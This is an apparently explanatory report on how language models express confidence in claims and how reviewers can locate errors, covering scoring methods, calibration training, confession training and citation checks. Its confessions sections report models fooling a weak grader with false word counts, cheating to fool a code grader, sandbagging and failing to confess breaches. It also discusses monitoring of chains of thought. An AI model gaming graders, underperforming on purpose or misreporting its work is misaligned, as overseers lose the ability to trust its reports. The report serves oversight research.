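Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, break ties by using the probabilities behind the digits. When a model writes "95", it has also given some probability to an 8 in the first place or a 0 in the second. Their method replaces each digit with its average over all ten possible digits, weighted by probability:

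confidence = Σ 10d × P(first digit is d) + Σ d × P(second digit is d)

Suppose a model writes "95" for two claims. For the first claim, the first digit is 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3. For the second, these probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05. For both claims, the second digit is 5 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0. Weighting the possible digits by their probabilities gives the first claim a score of 87 + 4 = 91 and the second 89.5 + 4 = 93.5, so the first now ranks as weaker.

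Merdjanovska and colleagues tested this on four classification tasks with the open model Qwen3-32B. In one task, classifying short texts as positive or negative, the model used only eight confidence values, and more than half of its scores were exactly 95%. Setting aside the least certain 23.6% of answers left the rest 97.9% accurate. To reach 98%, a reviewer had to set aside 39.7%, because the model used no confidence value that would give a cutoff in between. With weighted digits, the reviewer could reach 98% by setting aside 28.1%.

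The weighting needs only one reply per item, but it mostly makes the steps between scores finer and barely improves the ranking. Average AUROC over the four tasks rose from 0.661 to 0.670. Asking for the two most likely answers with a probability for each did better, at 0.689, although it left nearly as many ties. The weighting also requires token probabilities, which many commercial models don't return.

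Ties can also distort comparisons between methods. Merdjanovska and colleagues scored five methods by the accuracy of the answers that remain as a reviewer sets aside more of the uncertain ones. One method, agreement among four sampled answers, produces ties because it can take only a few values. It ranked first when they drew straight lines between the available cut-offs, but last when they counted only the cut-offs a reviewer could actually set. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) fixes the number of checks, draws at random among items tied at the cut-off, and averages over the possible draws. That approach suits a reviewer who will check exactly eight claims, while counting only the available cut-offs suits one who wants a rule such as "check everything below 90%".

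### Comparing claims in pairs

Another way to avoid ties is to ask only which of two answers the model is surer of. Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, matched each question with other questions chosen at random, showed the model its own answers and asked which one it was more confident about. They then turned the results into a ranking, as chess federations do with the results of games. One of the formulas they used, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each item a score s so that:

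probability that the model prefers item i to item j = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

An item that scores 3 should win three quarters of its comparisons with an item that scores 1. A computer searches for the scores that best fit all the comparisons, which may contradict each other.

The study tested five models from 2023 and 2024 on 14 sets of multiple-choice questions. It measured accuracy on the models' most confident answers, averaged over every share of answers a user might keep. Pairwise comparison raised this measure by an average of 3.5 points over asking for a confidence score directly. The gain was 6.1 points for Llama 3.1 405B but only 1.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose direct scores were already good. When GPT-4o had to compare questions without seeing its answers, the measure fell from 87.2% to 81.9%, so its comparisons drew on the answers as well as the difficulty of the questions.

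Most of these results used up to 15 comparisons per question. At that rate, a briefing of 40 claims would take up to 600 prompts, compared with 40 for scoring each claim separately. With five comparisons per question, the method still beat repeated direct scoring by 0.9 and 2.2 points for the two models tested this way. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest extending the method to long texts, but they tested it only on multiple-choice answers.

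### Rating claims together or one at a time

Zhao and colleagues studied long answers, which are closer to a briefing. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini-3-Flash wrote paragraphs about people and about little-known subjects from Wikipedia, which yielded 7,407 claims labelled true or false. The models then rated the claims in several ways. In the joint version, the model received the whole paragraph in one prompt, split it into claims and gave a confidence for each. In the one-by-one version, each claim had its own prompt and the model chose from seven phrases between "Certainly false (0%)" and "Certainly true (100%)". In a third version, the model judged each claim true or false ten times, and the share of "true" replies was the score.

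| How the model rated its claims | AUROC, DeepSeek-V3.1 | AUROC, Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| All together | 0.52–0.54 | 0.53–0.58 |
| One at a time | 0.64–0.65 | 0.67–0.68 |
| One at a time, true or false, ten times | 0.72 | 0.77–0.79 |

The joint ratings were barely better than chance. Rating the claims separately helped, and asking a simple question ten times helped more, perhaps partly because this allows eleven different scores. Zhao and colleagues' own method, which measures how closely each claim is tied to ten newly sampled answers, did best, with AUROCs from 0.81 to 0.86.

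Besides covering all the claims at once, the joint prompt made the model split the text and rate it in the same reply. It also reserved the lowest scores for claims that are obviously wrong or that anyone would find difficult, and gave the exact population of an ordinary town as an example. A true but obscure figure should therefore get a low score. The gap between 0.53 and 0.65 shows that this joint prompt was poor, but not how much of the problem came from rating claims together.

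In the biography test by Meyer and colleagues, DeepSeek Flash also gave all its confidence ratings in one reply, yet the AUROC was 0.884. That figure is based on only five known errors, and the task was easier in some ways because the model rated a few claims as it wrote them instead of splitting a finished paragraph into claims.

A model's confidence in an answer also depends on whether the answer is presented as its own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, gave six open models the same answers to multiple-choice questions, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher in the first case, depending on how the model was asked for its confidence, and calibration was worse. A reviewer may therefore get more realistic percentages by pasting the claims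 into a new conversation than by asking in the one that produced the text. The study measured calibration, not ranking, so it doesn't show whether the order of the claims would improve too.

### "List the claims you are least sure of"

Many users ask for a check list in roughly these words, at the end of the conversation in which the model wrote the text. This is direct selection, made harder because the model has to find the claims in its own prose, judge them together and decide how many to list, all in one reply. The models that dela Cruz and colleagues tested often failed to return the right number of items, even when they were given a numbered list and an exact target.

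The evidence favours numbering the claims and asking about each one in a fresh prompt. If that takes too long, the reviewer can ask for a fixed number of the weakest claims, repeat the request a few times with the claims shuffled each time, and first check the claims that are listed most often. A claim that appears on only one of five lists may have been picked because of its position, and claims that are never listed can still be false.

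Some evidence from newer models supports sorting answers by confidence. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) divided the answers of several models into the least confident 30%, the middle 40% and the most confident 30%. Accuracy generally rose from one group to the next, though not in every model. A reviewer who starts with the least confident answers should usually find more errors than one who picks answers at random.

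By contrast, *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports that models from four open families, including Llama 3.1 and Mistral, were more confident in their fabrications than in their correct answers. The AUROC was between 0.28 and 0.36, so checking the least confident answers first would have found fewer errors than checking at random. In the tweet study, separate scoring with Llama and Mistral models was slightly better than random. Whether sorting helps therefore seems to depend on the kind of error as well as the model, and it did worse than random on invented facts, which a reviewer of a briefing most needs to find.

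A model's list of its weakest items may also reflect what is hard for models in general more than where this model went wrong. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) compared the confidence of 20 leading models on six benchmarks. When retrieving facts, the models largely agreed on which questions were difficult and differed mainly in how readily they declared themselves confident. Once the researchers removed the questions on which all the models agreed, confidence was almost useless for predicting performance. This conflicts with Kadavath and colleagues' earlier finding that each of two models was slightly better at predicting its own successes than the other's. If Moran and Whiting are right, a second model's list of items to check would be about as useful as one from the model that wrote the text.

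None of these experiments asked a current model to pick the weakest claims from a long report it had just written. The tweets were separate messages, but claims in a report often depend on each other, and a model that has built an argument on a false figure may be less likely to list it. The experiments also didn't compare wordings of the request, such as "least sure of" and "most likely to be wrong". The wording could matter because a model could be unsure of a claim when the evidence is mixed, yet quite sure of one that a reviewer would quickly find to be false.

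## Training experiments: teaching models to mark claims as they write

A check list has to be requested separately after the text is finished. Developers can also train a model to attach a confidence to each claim as it writes, so that the reviewer receives the text and the flags together. They mostly use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an answer, a program scores it (the score is called the reward), and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In a common version called GRPO, the model answers each question several times, and training favours the answers that score above the group's average.

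### Why an honest number earns the most

An ordinary reward gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The stated confidence doesn't count, so a model loses nothing by writing "99%" after every guess. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the answer's Brier score as a penalty. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states a confidence of q, the penalty is (1 − q)² when the answer is right and q² when it is wrong. On average:

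expected penalty = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) doesn't depend on q, so the model can reduce its penalty only by bringing q closer to p, and the penalty is lowest when the two are equal. If an answer is right 60% of the time, stating 60% gives an average penalty of 0.24 points. Stating 90% raises the average to 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33, and so does stating 30%.

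The penalty alone would teach a bad habit. An absurd answer with a stated confidence of 0 is certain to be wrong and costs nothing, so the model would do best by answering every question absurdly. Adding the point for a right answer removes this incentive:

expected reward = p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

If the model accurately states the probability p that its answer is right, its expected reward is p². An answer with a 60% chance of being right therefore earns 0.36 on average, one with an 80% chance earns 0.64, and the absurd answer earns 0. The model gets the highest expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that probability accurately.

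Other penalties also favour honest reporting of confidence but can fail at this last step. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026) bases its reward on the logarithmic score, which penalises a right answer by −ln q and a wrong one by −ln(1 − q). This penalty is also lowest on average when q equals p, but it has no upper limit. If a developer subtracted it from the point for a right answer, an answer honestly marked 60% would score 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, less than the absurd answer's 0. Damani and colleagues chose the Brier penalty because it never exceeds 1.

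They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions. Each came with eight paragraphs, but for two thirds of the questions, one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer were missing. With the ordinary reward, the model answered 63.0% of the test questions correctly and had a calibration error of 0.37. With the Brier penalty, the error was 0.03 and accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1%. Telling the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number lowered its error only to 0.34.

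The derivation shows which stated confidences receive the highest reward, but a model may not find them. Reinforcement learning can only reward confidences that the model sometimes states. A model that rates nearly everything at 90 or 95% will rarely try 40%, so it will rarely be rewarded for it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore proposes first training the model on example answers with suitable confidences. Such training can also reduce accuracy. In a mathematics experiment by Damani and colleagues, training on 500 written examples of how to analyse uncertainty raised the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.78, but accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

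This reward doesn't prevent confident errors. If a model can't distinguish its few false claims about office-holders from the true ones, it still gets the highest reward by stating high confidence in all of them.

### Confidence statements that readers can use

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, were the first to train a model to write long texts with calibrated statements of confidence. They define a text as calibrated if its readers can make calibrated forecasts about related questions. For example, when doctors read a model's notes and conclude that a diagnosis is 60% likely, that diagnosis should be right in 60% of such cases. Because the definition depends only on the reader's forecast, it covers "I estimate 60%", "I am fairly sure" and a list of alternatives.

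Llama 2 7B was trained in two steps. First, it wrote several paragraphs on each topic, and a stronger model merged them into one, with wording that reflected how often each claim appeared. A claim found in nine paragraphs out of ten might become "I am 90% sure that". Llama learned to write such summaries directly. In the second step, it wrote a paragraph on the topic of a trivia question, and a simulated reader used the paragraph to give each possible answer a probability. The reward was the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. If the reader gives that answer 70%, the reward is ln 0.7 = −0.36, and if the reader gives it 10%, the reward is ln 0.1 = −2.30.

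Both human and simulated readers made much better calibrated forecasts from these paragraphs than from paragraphs by models trained only to be accurate, and the forecasts were at least as accurate. With simulated readers, the result also held for science and biomedical questions. Band and colleagues told readers to ignore what they already knew, so the experiment tested the text alone, not how well an informed reviewer would use it.

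The model also wrote biographies, which it had not been trained to write. In one, about the racing car designer Rory Byrne, it gave 90% confidence to the claim that he had won several design awards, including the Loeb Award, but the well-known prize of that name is for business journalism. It also expressed uncertainty about whether Byrne was born in Ireland or Scotland. He is from South Africa, so this flag would direct a reviewer to a claim that needed checking but suggest two wrong answers.

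In biographies, the trained models' claims were more often true than those of the models trained for accuracy. Band and colleagues attribute this partly to the claims being less precise, which also gives a reviewer less to look up.

### A score after every sentence

A program can sort numbers more easily than phrases such as "I believe". Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, trained two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, to add a score from 0 to 10 to every sentence. The work appeared in 2025 and came out in the ACL conference proceedings in July 2026. For the Marrowby briefing, the output might look like this:

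> Marrowby's tram line opened in 1998 (9/10). At the opening, Mayor Ruth Aldane called the line "a promise kept to everyone who walks" (4/10). The city's transport commissioner is Tomas Verrin (10/10).

The training works as follows:

1. The model learns the format from texts that already carry suitable scores.
2. It writes new texts, with scores, about subjects that people have raised with chatbots.
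3. A grader compares each sentence with search results on the subject and rates how factual it is, also from 0 to 10.
4. The program rewards the model for scores that match the grader's.

With the grader's rating f and the model's score c both written as fractions, and R a constant that sets the scale:

reward for a sentence = 1 + [f × ln c + (1 − f) × ln(1 − c)] / R

The penalty for a completely false sentence is 0.69/R if the model gives it a score of 5 and 2.30/R if it gives it a 9. The reward is logarithmic, so in principle the model could earn reward by writing nonsense and scoring it 0. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues guarded against this by adding smaller rewards for qualities such as informativeness, and found that the texts stayed about as long and as accurate as before.

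A second version of the method uses DPO, which trains a model to favour the better text in each pair. Both texts have the same sentences, but one has the grader's scores and the other has random wrong scores.

The researchers tested the models in two settings. In free-form tagging, the model scores its text as it writes. In iterative tagging, it receives a finished text and scores one sentence at a time. Iterative tagging allows a fairer comparison because the text stays fixed, and it suits a reviewer who already has a draft. The table gives Llama's results, with iterative tagging for the three trained versions. Rank correlation measures how closely the ranking of sentences by score matches their ranking by factuality.

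| Method | Calibration error, chatbot subjects | Rank correlation, chatbot subjects | Calibration error, biographies | Rank correlation, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence without training | 0.221 | 0.134 | 0.253 | 0.108 |
| Repeated sampling (LUQ) | 0.215 | 0.568 | 0.295 | 0.638 |
| LoVeC, trained on examples only | 0.152 | 0.511 | 0.258 | 0.560 |
| LoVeC with GRPO | 0.025 | 0.570 | 0.042 | 0.647 |
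| LoVeC with DPO | 0.050 | 0.604 | 0.073 | 0.656 |

LoVeC's training improved both calibration and ranking a great deal over asking an untrained model, but it mainly improved calibration over repeated sampling with LUQ. A reviewer who starts with the lowest scores would do about as well with LUQ as with LoVeC. The calibration gap may overstate LoVeC's advantage, because its training fits the scores to the grader's scale, while LUQ had no labelled examples to adjust to. Combining the two kinds of score raised the rank correlation by about 5 points on average, so each seems to pick up some errors that the other misses.

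LoVeC is also faster. On 792 test prompts, Gemma finished the texts and scores about 20 times faster than LUQ. A reviewer could have scores on every draft in almost no extra time. But only someone with access to a model's weights can train it this way, so users of a commercial chatbot have to wait for its developer to do it.

A score still covers a whole sentence. If one of the three claims in sentence 6 of the briefing is wrong, the grader might give the sentence 7 out of 10, and the model would learn to write 7. The reviewer can't tell whether a 7 means that the whole sentence is probably right or that about a third of it is wrong.

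### Reasoning claim by claim

*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) introduced a method called CURE in April. The model reasons about the request, then lists separate claims and gives each a confidence from 0 to 1. It drops claims below a threshold that the user can set, writes the answer from the rest, and shows their confidences in the text. With a threshold of 0.5 and the ratings from the first check list, the Marrowby briefing would lose the mayor's quotation (0.40) but keep the household figure (0.60) and Verrin (0.95).

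Liu and Wang trained Llama-3.1-8B in three stages:

1. **Form.** The model learns to list relevant claims that a reviewer can check separately and that match its reasoning.
2. **Confidence.** VeriScore, a checking tool, compares the claims with evidence. Another model then corrects the confidences and leaves the claims alone, and DPO trains the model to favour the corrected version.
3. **Accuracy.** GRPO gives 1 point for each true claim and charges 0.6 points for every claim, true or false. This stage doesn't train the confidence numbers directly.

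In the accuracy stage, a claim with probability p of being true earns p − 0.6 on average, so the model gains by including only claims more than 60% likely to be true.

They also tried training confidence and accuracy together, with a reward much like the one Damani and colleagues used for short answers. About 95% of the confidences ended up above 0.9. As the model made fewer errors, it could easily earn reward by giving high confidence everywhere. On FactBench, a set of requests for factual answers, the best AUROC from joint training was 0.621, compared with 0.667 for the three-stage training.

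Liu and Wang also blame GRPO, which compares whole answers. Those answers make different claims, and the differences can obscure how well the confidences fit. GRPO did no better when they used it for confidence alone. But LoVeC learned well-calibrated scores with GRPO, so the problem may lie in how CURE rewards or structures its answers.

CURE made the answers more accurate. The share of true claims rose from 74.5% to 90.2% on LongFact, which asks for long factual answers, and from 45.7% to 65.9% in biographies. Its confidence scores improved less evenly. Compared with the original model's token probabilities, the AUROC rose from 0.541 to 0.667 on FactBench and from 0.591 to 0.669 on LongFact, but fell from 0.691 to 0.676 in biographies, where calibration error rose from 0.124 to 0.189.

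Liu and Wang attribute the biography result to the original model often being wrong and giving uniformly low confidence. That could explain its good calibration but not its AUROC, since uniform scores would give only 0.5. Even at an AUROC of 0.669, the false claim gets a higher confidence score than the true one in about a third of true-false pairs. CURE would help a reviewer of biographies mostly by leaving fewer errors to find.

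Raising the threshold removes more errors but also more true claims. As with conformal thresholds, a reviewer who has time can look up the low-scoring claims instead of removing them.

### Training the order of the scores

Training can reward a model for ranking its answers correctly by confidence, rather than for stating accurate percentages. This is enough if a reviewer only needs to know where to start checking. *When to Trust LLMs* (2024) introduced an early reward of this kind, which encourages the model to state higher confidence for better answers. *ORCE* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains confidence separately from answers. The model writes its answer first and then states its confidence, so training the confidence doesn't directly disturb the answer. The method samples several answers to estimate how likely each one is to be right, and rewards confidences that follow the same order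 as those estimates.

*Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula for a similar method. For a better answer with confidence a and a worse one with confidence b, the penalty is:

penalty = max(0, m − (a − b))

Here m is the smallest acceptable gap. If m is 0.1, and the model gives the better answer 0.7 and the worse one 0.8, the penalty is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The penalty is zero if the model gives them 0.95 and 0.80, but also if it gives them 0.25 and 0.10. The formula therefore trains the model to rank the answers correctly, but doesn't correct numbers that are all too high or all too low. It also compares answers to the same question, while a check list has to compare different kinds of claims, such as a date, a quotation and a fare.

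Li and colleagues report better calibration and better prediction of errors on reasoning and knowledge questions, with accuracy largely unchanged. How much this helps with confident errors depends on how the method estimates which answers are likely to be right. If it relies on agreement between samples, the training will reward high confidence in errors the model repeats every time.

### Confessions

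A claim can also need checking because of how the model produced it. The model may have ignored an instruction, taken a shortcut or invented a figure to fill a gap. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that trains a model to report such behavior in a second output, called a confession.

After the model answers, it receives a system message (an instruction from the operator, separate from the user's request) to write the confession. The model lists every instruction and goal the answer should have met, explains whether the answer met each one, and lists any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate grader scores the confession for honesty. The reward for the answer doesn't depend on the confession or its score, so a model that cheated can keep the reward for cheating and get more reward by admitting it.

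In one test, the model had to write a letter from a chef in sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. It put "(12)" after a first sentence that has 11 words, and labelled the other sentences in the same way. In its confession, it said it had tried to alternate the lengths and failed. Without the confession, a reader would have had to count the words to discover this.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model from 2025, to confess when it broke instructions, and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That is a percentage of all cases, including those in which the model followed its instructions, so the share of breaches it failed to confess must be higher. For example, if the model broke instructions in 20% of cases, it would have failed to confess 22% of those breaches.

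*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why honesty should be the easiest way to earn the reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the program that grades it. Cheating then earns more than trying to solve the task. When the model has to confess, a lie might also have a 50% chance of fooling the grader. But the model can instead point to the line of code where it cheated, which a grader can usually confirm. If honest confessions convince the grader more than half the time, honesty earns more than lying.

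This argument works for cheating because the model can point to what it did, but a model that has learned a false fact has no such evidence of its error. In the Marrowby briefing, it would list "name the transport commissioner" among its goals and report that it had met this one. OpenAI likewise found that nearly all the missed confessions came from cases in which the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't recognised its mistake.

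A confession could still help with other claims in the briefing. If the official had told the model to use only the annual report, the model could admit that it took the household figure from memory. Unlike a score of 60%, that admission would show the official which instruction the model had broken. The model could also list the mayor's words among its uncertainties.

### Confessions and the model's reasoning

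A reviewer or a monitoring program can also look for bad behaviour in a model's chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes while working through a problem before answering. In the chef example, the model wrote there that exact counts would be hard and that it should approximate.

Barak and colleagues compared chains of thought with confessions by giving a monitoring program one, the other or both. In many cases the monitor did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought, though in some cases the confession improved its results. The comparison didn't suit confessions very well, because several tests measured whether a hint or bias had influenced the answer rather than whether the model had done anything wrong.

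The chain of thought can also reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about, which a confession may miss because it follows a fixed form. But confessions still work when the model answers without written reasoning. They are also shorter and arranged by instruction, which would suit a reviewer with ten minutes better than several pages of reasoning.

### Do models learn to please the grader?

The grader of a confession has no answer key. It judges whether the confession lists every goal, gives an accurate account of each one and covers the model's uncertainties. A model could learn to satisfy the grader with long, careful-looking reports that are no more honest than its earlier ones.

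OpenAI tested this risk by using a deliberately weak model, which was poor at counting words, to grade both the answers and the confessions. The model being trained learned to fool the grader with false word counts in its answers, so the grader caught fewer and fewer of its failures. But its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all of its failures. This is good evidence that a weak grader can still train honest confessions when a failure is easy to confirm, as a wrong word count is once the confession points it out. The experiment didn't cover errors that are much harder to confirm, such as a made-up quote from a mayor.

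Another analysis makes it less likely that the model was just trying to please the grader. Barak and colleagues gave a separate judge a definition of the bad behaviour in each test and asked whether the confession admitted it. After training, the model more often said plainly that the behaviour had made it fail an objective, where before it had often said it was unsure. When there was no bad behaviour, training made little difference, so the model hadn't simply learned to confess to everything.

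The gain may come from more thorough reports rather than greater honesty. An untrained model that says it is unsure whether it cheated may not have checked carefully. A more thorough report still helps a reviewer, but it would be less reassuring if the model had a reason to hide something. On tests for sandbagging (doing badly on purpose), the trained model seemed to do worse. Most of its failures were borderline cases in which it admitted to giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid a consequence of scoring well.

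The same objection applies to scores on claims, though the studies used graders differently. In the GRPO version of LoVeC, a copy of the model graded claims during training, and GPT-4o graded the final tests. The model's scores did well with a grader it hadn't trained with, although both graders used the same kind of evidence. CURE used VeriScore both to label training claims and to measure the results, so some of its gain could come from learning which claims VeriScore accepts. A test with human checkers would show how much.

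### Confidence on an unfamiliar subject

A council can't expect a developer to have trained its model on tram reports, so it matters how accurate the model's confidence scores are on questions unlike those in its training. Damani and colleagues tested their Qwen model on six other question sets, covering trivia, obscure facts, common sense, science and mathematics. The table compares the new reward with other ways to get confidence scores from the same starting model. One of these, the classifier, is a second model trained to predict whether the ordinarily trained model's answers were right.

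| Method | ECE, training subject | AUROC, training subject | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary reward with a classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward with the Brier penalty | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Outside the training subject, the calibration error of the model that rated its own answers rose sevenfold, although it was still about half that of the untrained model. Its ranking hardly changed, while the classifier's got clearly worse, so the self-rating model had learned something more general. A model trained on mathematics carried over less well to other subjects, where its calibration error rose from 0.10 to 0.25 and its AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.60.

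LoVeC's calibration worsened much less on new subjects. Its GRPO version had an error of 0.025 on the kind of subject it had trained on, 0.042 on biographies and 0.062 on a mix of people, cities, films and companies. But these tests all asked for encyclopaedia-style paragraphs, while Damani and colleagues trained on questions about supplied documents and tested on subjects as different as school mathematics. Calibration on a briefing that mixes an annual report with local history could fall anywhere between the two sets of results.

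When only the percentages are wrong, a reviewer can correct them by checking a modest sample of claims. If a model gives 50 claims about trams an average confidence of 90% and only 40 turn out to be true, the council should expect about twice as many errors in similar briefings as the model's confidence implies. It can still check the lowest-rated claims first, provided that most of the false claims in the sample were among those rated lowest.

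## Checks against documents: markers for unsourced statements and numbers

When a model says it has no source for a claim, software can often check this without knowing whether the claim is true. For example, a program can search the Marrowby operator's annual report for a fare of 2 crowns, and the result doesn't depend on how confident the model was. A statement of doubt is different because it rests on the model's judgement of whether the claim is true, and even a well-trained model can judge badly.

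The search shows whether a document supports a claim, but not where the model got it. The opening year, for example, may come from the model's training data even if the report also states it. This rarely matters to a reviewer, who can read the passage either way. A failed search is harder to interpret, because the report may make the same point in other words.

### Four states of a number

Numbers and quotations are the easiest claims to match to a document, because a writer can't reword them much without changing them. A number in a model's text can be in one of four states, and each needs its own marker.

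| State | Example from the briefing | Marker | Work for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched in a document | The fare is 2 crowns | [annual report, p. 4] | Read the passage |
| Cited, but not in the cited document | 58 per cent of households own a car, with a citation to the annual report | [not in cited source] | Find the real source or remove the figure |
| Calculated | The line brings in 62,000 crowns a day | [31,000 × 2] | Check both inputs and the method |
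| Recalled from memory | The line opened in 1998 | [no source] | Find a document |

(The briefing gave no source for the household figure. The citation is added here to show the second state.)

A wrong citation is worse than none. A reviewer who sees "[no source]" knows that the figure still needs a source, but a wrong citation to an annual report suggests that the figure came from it.

A program that checks numbers against a document has to compare the unit and the subject as well as the digits. A text search for "31,000" will miss "thirty-one thousand" and also "11.3 million passengers a year", which comes to about 31,000 a day. A search for "14" may also find "14 new trams" and count it as support for the length of the line.

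A model should show how it calculated a number. The figure of 62,000 crowns isn't in the report, so a search alone would mark it as unsourced. If the model writes the calculation beside the figure, a program can repeat the multiplication and look up both inputs. The arithmetic here is correct, but the calculation assumes that every passenger pays the full fare, and repeating it doesn't test that assumption.

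### Self-labelling and matching

The simplest way to get these markers is to have the model label its own text. The council official could add this to the request:

> After every statement or number that does not come from the attached report, write [no source]. After every number you calculated, show the calculation.

Self-labelling needs no extra software and works for any kind of claim. But it relies on the model to identify where its words came from, and a model that mistakes its memory for the report will label the claim wrongly.

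Alternatively, a separate program can compare the finished text with the documents. It first has to identify which sentences need a source. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains research agents, uses a language model for this step. The model is prompted to require a citation for any sentence that introduces a concrete fact, a number, a comparison or an attribution, but not for one that only introduces a topic or sums up claims already cited. Without a rule like this, a tool would put "[no source]" even after topic sentences such as "Trams matter to many cities".

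Next, the program looks for support. Plain text matching works for quotations and many numbers, but not for paraphrases. To check a paraphrase, the program usually asks a language model whether the passage supports the claim, so the check again depends on a model's judgement. This is still easier for the model than recalling the fact, because the passage is in its input.

A system can also combine the designs by having the model point to a passage and a program check that the passage exists and matches. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic's Citations API, a service for software developers, returns references to the exact characters in a source document. The paper also cites a study that compared adding citations during writing with adding them afterwards and found a consistent trade-off between covering more claims and citing correctly.

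A record of everything the model did is less useful than a link for each claim. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) makes this point about deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with little supervision. If a log lists 40 pages that an agent opened before it wrote about the tram fare, the reviewer would still have to search all 40 to find the one that gives the fare.

### Coloured underlines for quotations

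Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, tested a combined design with 26 creative professionals, including journalists, film-makers and game designers. Their tool answered questions about climate stories from a collection of 162 documents. An open model, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote the answers and had to support them with word-for-word quotations and numbered citations. A program then looked for each quotation in the documents:

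1. It removed formatting and punctuation and looked for the same words in the same order. An exact match scored 1.0.
2. If there was no exact match, it looked for a passage that shared a large part of the wording. This fuzzy match allowed for paraphrases and omissions, and scored between 0.4 and 1.0.
3. If only isolated keywords matched, at least three of them, the quotation scored below 0.4.

Quotations that scored 0.8 or more got a green underline, those from 0.4 to 0.8 a yellow one, and the rest a red one. Clicking on a quotation opened the document at that passage. A fuzzy match can score above 0.8, so a green quotation may not be exact. For example, a long quotation that leaves out the word "not" might still be green.

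The model produced 1,340 quotations, and the program gave 84 of them a medium or low score. Xu and colleagues checked all 84 by hand and confirmed that 79 were wrong. The model had made up 37, attributed 36 to the wrong source and paraphrased six. The other five were false alarms. Yellow and red underlines therefore marked a real error 94% of the time, compared with about half the time for the SpanUQ probe's flags. The tasks were very different, but the result shows how precise a flag can be when a program can check the model's output against a text.

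Nobody audited the other 1,256 quotations, which the program had rated as strong matches. If 2% of them were wrong, the underlines caught 76% of all the errors and missed about 25. If 10% were wrong, they caught only 39% and missed about 126. The study gives good evidence for trusting a yellow or red underline but doesn't show how far to trust a green one.

The 79 errors are also evidence about self-labelling, because the model had instructions to quote word for word and cite its source, and at least 6% of its quotations didn't follow them.

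Each participant edited scripts for 20 minutes with the underlines and 20 minutes without them. Both versions had numbered badges that opened the source. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the underlines had no effect.

| Average per person | Without underlines | With underlines | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hovers over citations | 3.46 | 21.35 | below 0.001 |
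| Source documents opened | 1.77 | 2.58 | 0.256 |
| Source views under 30 seconds | 0.35 | 1.31 | 0.040 |
| Trust in the tool (1 to 7) | 4.58 | 5.11 | 0.036 |
| Ease of checking (1 to 7) | 5.19 | 5.38 | 0.673 |

The sixfold rise in hovers came from the coloured underlines, which the plain version didn't have. They received 525 of the 555 hovers with the new version, while hovers over the badges fell from about 90 to 30. Some people may have used the underlines instead of the badges, and others may have moved the mouse over the underlined text while reading. The colours did direct attention, though. Among the 18 people who hovered over both underlines and badges, each low-scoring quotation got 3.24 hovers on average and each high-scoring one got 0.86.

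The increase in source views that Xu and colleagues report in their summary could easily be due to chance. The rise in short views is also weak evidence, because they compared 16 measures and didn't report correcting for multiple comparisons. Trust rose, but they didn't measure whether participants noticed the wrong quotations, so there is no evidence that people caught more errors. Readers may take a green underline or unmarked text to mean that a claim is true.

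The new version also made quotations clickable and added a three-dimensional map of the documents. Only six people used the map, so it probably had little effect, but the clickable quotations may explain some of the results.

### Do citations support the claims beside them?

Most citations in AI answers follow a paraphrase, which is harder to check than a quotation. Onweller and colleagues had 14 models write research reports, using questions from a set of 130. A program paired each sentence with its citations and opened the linked pages. A language model then judged whether each page was on the right subject and whether it supported the facts in the sentence.

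| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

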